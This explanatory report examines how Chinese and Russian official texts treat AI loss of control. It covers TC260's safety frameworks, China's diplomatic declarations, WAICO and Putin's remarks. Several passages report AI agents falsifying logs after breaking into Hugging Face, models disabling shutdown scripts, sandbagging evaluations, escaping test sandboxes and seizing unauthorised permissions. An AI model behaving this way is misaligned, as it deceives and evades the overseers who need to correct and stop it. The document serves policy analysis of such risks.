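# Chinese and Russian official positions on AI loss of control

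## What loss of control means and who speaks for each government

Loss of control is a situation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Researchers worry about it most with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with AI agents, systems that run code, use websites or take other actions with little step-by-step human direction. Chinese regulators have named the risk in published frameworks since 2024, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, has raised it with the US president. Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, asked in November 2026 for limits on what AI agents may do without a human, though he spent more of the same speech on foreign software and cyberattacks. It is hard to judge from such statements alone whether either government would act with others in an emergency.

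### Definitions

Experts disagree about how severe an incident must be to count as loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, including China. It reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition to limit emergency planning to catastrophes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the term more broadly as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It does not require the loss to be permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*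 (2026) adds that people can give control away passively, with no AI system working against them.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature, found no agreed meaning of "loss of control" and proposed three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, up to human extinction.

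The choice of definition matters for diplomacy. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This was probably a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, but it hardly counts as loss of control under the definition in Bengio and colleagues' report. The broader sense, in which people cannot *readily* stop the system, is more useful for reading official positions because an incident like this is far more likely than human extinction to make one government call another.

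### Two risks that official texts mix in

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system that obeys them, such as fraud, propaganda or an attack on a network. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from loss of control, which they class as a malfunction. Dependence on foreign technology is the danger that another state will cut off chips, models or software, or use them to spy or spread its own values. This also differs from loss of control, because the system still does what someone wants.

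Governments discuss loss of control together with other AI risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest guidance from a Chinese standards committee, puts attackers who use AI against networks, models that refuse an order to shut down, and countries that use export controls to block supplies of chips and software in a single catalogue of risks. On 15 September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and in the same statement promised rules against its "abuse and misuse", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported.

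Putin did much the same on 26 November. TASS's *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference* reports that he warned that outsiders could press a "button" and stop everything working, and that AI can multiply people's mistakes or malicious intent. Only his third point bears directly on loss of control. He wanted rules to list the actions that AI may not carry out without a human, according to Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026).

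It matters whether a government fears misuse, dependence or loss of control, because the remedies differ. A government that fears misuse polices users, while one that fears dependence builds its own chips and models and has good reason to tell its rivals less. Loss of control gives rivals a reason to talk, because the system's owner did not choose the harm and may want it stopped as much as the victim does. But an AI agent attacking a hospital on its own looks to the hospital much like a foreign attack, and the victim's government may be unable to tell which it is facing until someone on the other side explains what happened.

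### Anquan, bezopasnost and shikong

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that this ambiguity often makes it unclear which extreme risks a Chinese writer means. Translators choose between the two case by case. Chinese drafters called one standard for generative AI "basic security requirements" in English, while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" through most of its translation. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, uses both words in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. TC260's bilingual framework has "safety" in its title and "cybersecurity" in the committee's name, and the Chinese for both contains *anquan*.

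The ambiguity also affects what the rules cover. Another generative AI standard that CSET translated names more than 30 *anquan* risks. It covers biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, gives guidelines on how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system, and requires a security assessment of the hardware supply chain. A Chinese company could meet much of such a standard without testing whether anyone can switch its model off.

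Russian *bezopasnost* has the same double meaning. Putin said that Russia must set its own requirements for the *bezopasnost*, quality and behaviour of its models. *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, translates the word as "safety". In the Russian text in RIA Novosti Crimea's *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026), the sentence directly follows a complaint that models trained on foreign values shape the minds of millions of users, a concern that English readers will not associate with "safety".

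English terminology is also less consistent than it looks. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy criticised the change as a possible narrowing of focus. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (SI), so an American text on SI is not necessarily about machines cleverer than people.

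A better word to search for in Chinese is *shikong* (失控), literally "lose control", which TC260 itself translates as "loss of control". But the committee uses it both for AI agents that their operators can no longer control and for a single machine malfunctioning in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles. The surest evidence that a text is about AI loss of control is therefore a description of a system that resists correction, hides what it can do or takes resources that nobody gave it.

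### Who speaks officially

An official position is what a government says or does through its leaders, ministries, laws, votes or signed texts. Scientists, companies and newspapers in both countries may influence this position and have close ties to the state, but their statements do not commit the government.

In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the official position. Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. TC260's September framework uses the same wording. The foreign ministry presents the position abroad through its spokesmen, its diplomats at the United Nations and a senior official for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo. The science ministry handles research policy and ethics, and its vice-minister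 Wu Zhaohui represented China at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain.

Domestic rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes it as the lead body on AI controls and standards. The CAC also polices online speech, which is another reason to check what *anquan* means in its documents. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts the technical texts. It prepared the 2026 framework with research institutes and companies under CAC guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Such frameworks are official guidance but not law.

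Other parts of the Chinese state have different concerns. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, a fear about foreign capability. State newspapers are harsher. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in the same month China Daily dismissed American calls for a slowdown as a "coordinated play". The newspaper's remark is commentary, but the foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering", made the same day, is an official position.

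In Russia, the president has authority over AI policy. According to Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*, Putin created a commission on AI in February 2026 and has now told it to revise the national AI strategy, while the government works through tasks he set in September, with a report due by 1 March 2027. The foreign ministry speaks for Russia at the United Nations and in arms control talks.

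Putin's main venue for remarks on AI is AI Journey, a yearly Moscow conference organised by Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that also develops and sells AI. Vedomosti's *Путин принимает участие в конференции AI Journey* (2026) notes that he spoke there in both 2025 and 2026. Sberbank's executives are not officials, and speakers at the conference have strong reason to talk about adoption first and danger second.

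When governments meet, each side publishes its own summary, or readout, and the two can differ. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, while the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a general wish that AI remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints the two accounts side by side. Officials use "human control" to describe people keeping the final say over an AI system, but they rarely define the phrase, which may mean an officer who approves a strike or an engineer with an off switch.

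### Operational cooperation

Operational cooperation means agreed procedures for one state to warn another, share technical facts or act at the other's request during an incident. A shared principle does not meet this definition, nor does a hotline without an agreement on when to use it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working procedure between Washington and Beijing would require both governments to have rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents domestically. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to handle it. He suggested an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country as a likely trigger.

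The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 did not yet meet that description. The White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify its use, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish a channel, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

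### Ranking the evidence

Official acts differ in what they cost the government that performs them. The scale below runs from cheap to costly.

| Act | What it costs | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | Almost nothing | Praise abroad |
| Signed text | Critics can quote it back | A seat at the table |
| Vote | A recorded choice, often on wording that others drafted | Loyalty to a bloc, or hostility to one |
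| Binding domestic rule | Money and delay for the country's own firms | Power over companies and over speech |
| Working procedure with a rival | Secrets, and the admission that something went wrong | Status, or hope of relief from export controls |

The steps differ in how binding they are. Most UN General Assembly votes are not binding, so a vote may commit a government to very little. TC260's frameworks are not binding either. A mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents would be, and China has begun drafting one, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

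An act that requires a government to give something up is stronger evidence of belief, because a government without the belief is less likely to do it. Students of international relations call this costly signalling. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to fear loss of control or to be indifferent to it. After the government acts, the observer updates those odds by multiplying them by the chance that a fearful government would act this way and dividing by the chance that an indifferent one would. If 95 in 100 fearful governments would give a speech about human control, and 90 in 100 indifferent ones would too, a speech moves the odds only from 1:1 to about 1.06:1. If 40 in 100 fearful governments would open their incident files to a rival, but only 5 in 100 indifferent ones would, opening the files moves the odds from 1:1 to 8:1. These numbers are invented, but real cases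 have the same structure.

Even an action that burdens a government is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control if the government has another reason to take it, because a government indifferent to the risk would then be more likely to do the same. A rule that requires companies to supervise their AI agents protects people from runaway software, but it also gives the regulator more power over those companies. A ban on foreign models in Russian ministries would cost money but mainly show a fear of foreigners. The best check is to look for details that no other motive explains. For example, testing whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators doesn't help a censor, so a government that demands such a test probably has loss of control in mind.

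A government's silence is weaker evidence of its views than its actions are. A government may believe that loss of control is a danger and still refuse to set up a procedure with a rival, because it distrusts the rival or has no staff to run the procedure.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **October 2023:** China issues the Global AI Governance Initiative, its statement of principles for governing AI worldwide.
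- **November 2023:** China signs the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit.
- **May 2024:** US and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **September 2024:** TC260 publishes the first AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **November 2024:** Joe Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026:** Three Chinese agencies issue a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control".
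- **July 2026:** Xi calls in Shanghai for AI to remain under human control.
- **14 September 2026:** TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its framework.
- **25 September 2026:** The White House announces a US–China incident channel and a Super Intelligence Dialogue.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen.
- **26 November 2026:** Putin calls at AI Journey for limits on the powers of AI agents.

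## What China has signed and proposed internationally

China asked for human control of AI at the United Nations before the first AI Safety Summit. At a Security Council briefing in July 2023, its ambassador listed human control among China's principles, along with equal access for developing countries and rules that respect national differences (Zhang Jun, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He wanted people to be able to halt AI at critical moments, a more specific proposal than most that Chinese diplomats have made since. China's wording on human control barely changed over the next three years, while the proposals around it grew into an international organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

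### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in Beijing on 18 October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), is a short statement of principles that no other country signed.

In the Initiative, China calls on "R&D entities", meaning the companies and institutes that build AI, to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. In the same paragraph, it calls for a testing system based on levels of risk and for tiered management that allows "rapid and effective response". The Initiative does not specify who would run the tests, what result would stop a release or what a response would involve, so a developer could accept the whole paragraph without changing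 its practices.

China is more pointed about the conduct of other governments. It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls, and given the date, the target was almost certainly the United States.

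*Global AI Governance Initiative* (Zhang, 2023) goes less far on institutions. In it, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI, but does not propose one. On 23 October 2023, Zhang sent the text to the UN secretary-general and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. This gave the Initiative a UN document number and put it before every member state, without requiring a vote.

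The Initiative also asks countries to make AI technologies publicly available under open-source terms, which is hard to reconcile with its clause on control. Once a developer releases a model this way, anyone can copy and alter it, and the developer cannot recall or shut down all the copies if the model later turns out to resist correction. China stresses open release because it benefits poorer countries, but a government that put loss of control first would at least have attached a condition. China attached a mild one in July 2026, when the statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai encouraged open-source development "in a responsible manner".

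### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks after the Initiative, China signed a declaration that other governments had drafted for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had invited China over objections from his own Conservative Party. His predecessor Liz Truss urged him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. Sunak (2023) answered the critics on the last day of the summit in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He argued that a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers from the start, and noted that China had now signed.

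*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, lists 28 countries and the European Union. China is among them, but Russia is not. The governments agreed that substantial risks may come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The Declaration goes further than the Initiative, in which China said in October that it wanted AI to be under human control. By signing the Declaration in November, China accepted an account of how that control could fail, which says the risks are hard to predict because developers do not fully understand what frontier models can do.

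The Bletchley Declaration's commitments are weakly worded. It gives developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and the signatories "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. The governments resolved to identify and understand the risks "and as appropriate act", but the declaration doesn't require anyone to report incidents.

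China signed the Declaration although it does not mention China's main trade complaints, which concern exclusive groups, export controls and supply chains. The text does include some language China likes. The governments agreed to work through existing international forums, to allow for "national circumstances" in how each classifies risk, and to help developing countries build capacity. Other delegations also wanted some of this, so the presence of these phrases does not show that they were concessions made to secure China's signature.

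Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui told the opening session that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and he called for making the technology available under open-source terms. The Declaration left out both points, which come almost word for word from the Initiative.

The following day a smaller group met to discuss how governments would test new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list. This was the part of the summit closest to a working arrangement, in which states would examine specific models. But China's absence shows little about its willingness to take part, because Britain had reserved part of the programme for countries it considered like-minded and had not invited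 China to join.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

China's response to the Seoul summit in May 2024 casts some doubt on whether it fully shares the concern about loss of control. Ministers there issued a statement much more explicit than Bletchley's, warning of models that could evade human oversight, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. According to press accounts at the time, China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did join a separate set of voluntary safety commitments by developers.

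The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025. According to press accounts, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain did not. The Paris text focuses on access, energy and work and contains little about catastrophic risk. China therefore joined a statement that hardly discussed loss of control after staying out of the Seoul statement, which described it in the most detail. Beijing may have had other reasons for not signing in Seoul, including discomfort with a process that Western governments had designed. Still, it passed up a good chance to put concern about loss of control in writing.

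China also appears to have endorsed the closing declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said there that he wanted to make human control "a technical reality -- not a slogan". China had been using the phrase "human control" for more than two years by then, and the American refusal left it as the only AI superpower asking for UN governance.

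### Capacity building at the United Nations

China's own contribution at the UN has been about helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power to use AI, rather than about loss of control. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in this work, known as AI capacity building. The resolution covers only civilian uses. The United States supported it, and China had earlier supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

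China followed up by setting up a group of friendly states to promote AI capacity building, issuing a plan for it, and publishing a progress report on the plan in October 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said when presenting the report that every country should obtain the basic capability to develop AI independently. Foreign Minister Wang Yi, speaking at the forum where China released the report, asked for a broadly agreed governance framework as soon as possible to ensure that humans control AI. Beijing has supported capacity building with a resolution, a plan, a group of states and a review after two years, while on human control it has asked for a framework.

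This order of priorities appeals to other governments. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Emphasising access to AI can therefore help a state win votes in the General Assembly.

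### The 2025 Action Plan

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new organisation to go with it. Geopolitechs (2025) summarises his speech as three suggestions: make AI accessible to all, innovate together, and govern jointly so that AI benefits humanity. The plan, in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good" and mostly covers infrastructure, data, energy, standards and industrial uses.

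The plan's passage on safety is more practical than the Initiative's. China asks countries to assess risks promptly, build testing systems, share information about threats and develop emergency response. An incident procedure would need countries to share threat information, and China proposed this in a general multilateral text a year before the incidents of 2026 made it urgent. But the plan has no threshold for sharing, no contact points and no list of what a government would have to disclose. These steps also cover AI safety as a whole, so a country could share only reports of deepfakes or data leaks and consider the request met.

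### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Wang Yi signed for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia were among the founders, and Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. According to Reuters, no country had formally announced that it would join until that week.

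Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more governments that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The total later reached 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a report from the Russian business site Klerk. The United States, where most of the companies that build the leading models are based, is not a member.

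WAICO's legal status in late 2026 is less clear than its membership. Klerk says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but the Russian government's decree accepting it took effect on the same day, so that date may apply only to Russia. WAICO did hold a first summit in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian foreign ministry official attacked "technological restrictions and unilateral coercive measures" there, in language close to that of China's 2023 Initiative.

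Its work looks much more like setting standards than responding to emergencies. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. (The RCC is a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, six of which were founding members.) Klerk adds joint research, education and the use of AI in industry and medicine. Neither account mentions warning other members of an incident or helping them to contain one. Common standards could still help a little, since engineers in two countries can compare a fault more quickly if they measure it the same way.

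WAICO also complicates China's claim that AI governance belongs at the UN. Caixin Global (2026) describes the organisation as operating outside the UN system. According to Xinhua, when a reporter asked how WAICO relates to the UN's own AI bodies, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that China has always favoured governance within the UN framework and would get WAICO running as soon as possible. He did not explain the relationship. Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some of the UN's standing.

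### The Shanghai statement of July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference the morning after the signing with *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). The conference closed with a fifteen-point chair's statement, China's summary as host. The statement does not bind the governments that attended, but it is the fullest account of AI risk in any of China's diplomatic texts. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) repeats that AI must always remain under human control and adds two points that are not in the 2023 Initiative.

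One concerns frontier models, and in it China asks leading companies to proceed with "prudence", to put guardrails on large models and to protect finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport from the effects of more capable systems. The other concerns AI agents, which must have "clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries" and mechanisms for tracing their actions and raising alerts. Those mechanisms would help engineers catch an agent that works outside its limits.

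The statement is also the only one of these texts in which China asks for emergency mechanisms "on a global scale", but the request appears in the point about terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. The point on human control mentions risk warning and emergency response systems without indicating whether any would operate across borders. Read literally, the statement would apply the global mechanism to a group that used an AI system to attack a power grid, but might not apply it to an AI agent that attacked the same grid on its own. The drafters may not have intended this gap, but a victim that could not yet tell which kind of attack it faced would not know whether the mechanism applied.

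### Comparing the texts

| Text | Loss of control | Duty | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | "Human control", undefined | Developers should keep AI under control | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Issues of control", with possible catastrophic harm | Developers bear a "strong responsibility"; governments resolve to cooperate | None apart from further summits |
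| UN capacity-building resolution, 2024 | Outside its subject | Countries should help poorer ones | None for incidents |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | General wish for controllable AI | Countries should assess risks | Information sharing and emergency response, without steps |
| Shanghai chair's statement, 2026 | "Human control", with limits on AI agents | Companies should add guardrails | Global emergency mechanisms, tied to misuse |
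| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Absent from the foreign ministry's summary | Members cooperate on development and governance | None in the published accounts of its functions |

Any safety duties in the texts fall mainly on developers, and most are worded as "should". None of the texts requires one government to contact another about a safety problem.

### Bargaining or shared concern

Many Western analysts read this record as bargaining, in which China talks about safety to gain a voice in writing the rules and a respectable setting for opposing export controls. Plenty of evidence supports this reading. The 2023 Initiative raises human control alongside complaints about technology barriers, and the Shanghai statement pairs human control with calls for stable supply chains and fair market access. Tanner and colleagues see in WAICO an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure". In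 DigiChina's *Forum*, a specialist discussion hosted by Stanford University, the editors likewise describe the 2026 conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch a different model of AI development from Washington's.

The bargaining view explains Bletchley less well, because China accepted language about catastrophic harm and got nothing on chips in return. But the invitation was itself valuable to China, which got to sit with the G7 countries at the first summit of its kind when critics in London wanted it kept out. So even a government indifferent to loss of control would probably have signed.

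The clause on AI agents is better evidence of real concern. Requirements for behavioural boundaries, tracing and alerts do not weaken export controls, and they have little appeal to countries that mainly want cheap access to models. They would also apply to Chinese companies, which are selling agents as quickly as their foreign competitors. Tanner and colleagues record that in the same month the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. The invitation could be about influence over standards as well as safety, but it does at least concern model testing, from which China was absent at Bletchley.

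If China does share the concern, it may want the UN to deal with it. Chinese diplomats have consistently asked for this since 2023, and in the Shanghai statement they back both the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue. Neither body could handle an emergency. The panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in their first report. The Dialogue met for two days in July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has given it no mandate beyond that. The UN would need new mechanisms to manage loss of control, and in the texts above China proposes none that would apply to an AI system acting on its own.

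Calling for UN governance also commits China to little while the United States refuses it. The international institution China proposes will not exist unless the United States joins, and until then China does not have to decide what inspectors would see in a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou.

Both motives are probably at work, and they usually support the same actions, since a UN forum gives China both a friendly majority and a place to discuss danger. Where they differ, China has so far put more diplomatic effort into access than into control. Its actions in WAICO are a fairly direct test of whether that is changing, because it does not need American consent to act there. At the first summit, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. A Chinese proposal that members report serious incidents to one another would be stronger evidence of a change, because China's own companies would have the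 most to report.

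## What China's own rules and plans say about loss of control

China's regulators have described loss of control to domestic companies in much more detail than its diplomats have abroad. Most of that detail is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document that the committee has revised every September since 2024. Binding rules deal mainly with content, personal data and network security. They would cover a model that escaped its developer's control, but mostly because of the damage it did.

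### The first framework, September 2024

TC260 released version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024 to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to the copy circulated by SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards. Loss of control is the last risk listed. In a single sentence, TC260 (2024) wrote that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The committee placed this under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order.

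The measures it recommended for ethical risks would do little about such a system. It advised developers to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and it called for emergency controls on AI used in government, critical infrastructure and public safety. Those controls would help if a power company's own AI system failed, but they would not stop a model that had copied itself from a laboratory to rented servers.

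Elsewhere in the document, TC260 made a more relevant proposal, which was for China to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold" and to require safeguards for them from design to maintenance. This would have singled out frontier models for their capabilities, regardless of who uses them, but TC260 did not set the threshold. Geopolitechs likens version 1.0 to a "declaration" of goals and principles, which fairly describes its treatment of loss of control.

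### Version 2.0, September 2025

TC260 published version 2.0 of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It issued this version jointly with the national computer emergency response centre, which handles cyberattacks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that research organisations and leading companies helped to draft it.

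Version 2.0 makes the scenario more specific. The Straits Times reports that it describes how AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gather resources, copy itself and seek power. A regulator who expects such a leap cannot count on smaller failures to show in time that new rules are needed.

Version 2.0 also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in governance logic and wrote that the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The CAC published his commentary on its website, and China Daily summarised it. The commentary is not binding, but the regulator was evidently comfortable with a reading in which human survival is at stake.

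TC260 rewrote its safety guidelines to give technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework also calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks. The paper sets the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters. TC260 repeated the request a year later in version 3.0, but the Chinese text asks only for active study of such guidelines.

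### Version 3.0 and the "self-accelerating trend"

Version 3.0 appeared in Jinan on 14 September 2026. Foreign commentators highlighted a warning in its preface. TC260 writes there that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (*zijiasu taishi*, 自加速态势), in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. The committee adds that people should watch warily whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control.

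The Chinese sentence is more alarming than the English summaries of it in one respect and less alarming in another. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, published in The Korea Times, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke quotes the trend and then discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a separate subject. TC260 names recursive self-improvement in the same sentence and says it is already visible. But the committee raises the loss of human control as an open question, and its concern is that humans might lose control of the technology's course, which could happen even if every individual model still obeyed its operator.

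Thorbecke also thinks TC260 released an English version with Western readers in mind. It probably did, but versions 1.0 and 2.0 came out in English too, so having an English version does not mean the warning was written for foreigners.

Version 3.0 also makes a change that is probably more important than the preface. The committee now lists disobedient behaviour among the technical defects of models, alongside false outputs and weak guardrails. It writes that a model pursuing a task may take permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities or refuse instructions. In 2024 TC260 treated loss of control as an ethical worry about the future and offered hardly any remedy. Classifying it as a defect means engineers are supposed to find and fix it.

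TC260 gives examples in a boxed passage and attributes them to industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse. Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores, similar to what happened at Hugging Face two months earlier. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to interrupt and their safety tests harder to trust.

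TC260 also covers this danger in its chapter on network security. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack, carry out the attack on its own and, in serious cases, cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that leave their test environments and attack real production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. By treating runaway agents as a cybersecurity matter, the regulators bring them under existing laws and under agencies that already have staff on call.

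TC260 also changed the wording of its general principles. In 2024 it promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and in 2026 it added risks to the survival and development of humanity. But promoting innovation is still the "first priority" in version 3.0.

### What version 3.0 recommends, and its legal force

The most practical part is an appendix on managing AI agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, TC260 wants each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, and wants a person to approve high-risk operations. It also wants organisations that retire an agent to cancel its credentials and end any processes still running.

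These steps limit the harm an agent can do even if nobody understands why it misbehaved. Suppose a company's purchasing agent starts to probe other firms' servers. If it has its own identity, investigators can tell its actions from the staff's, and if its permissions are narrow, it may not get far. If the company doesn't clear leftover processes, an agent may keep running with valid passwords while its owner believes it is off. But the steps assume that the company's permission system works, so they are a weaker defence against a frontier model that can find an unknown flaw in that system, the kind of model TC260 describes in its box.

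OhmyNews also lists five grades of risk, with detailed rules to follow for each industry, and regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies can try out new products under supervision and, under certain conditions, avoid liability. (These are unrelated to the sandboxes that models escape from, which are isolated computers for testing.) Relief from liability could make companies more willing to report failures to the authorities, though it also reduces the consequences they face for those failures.

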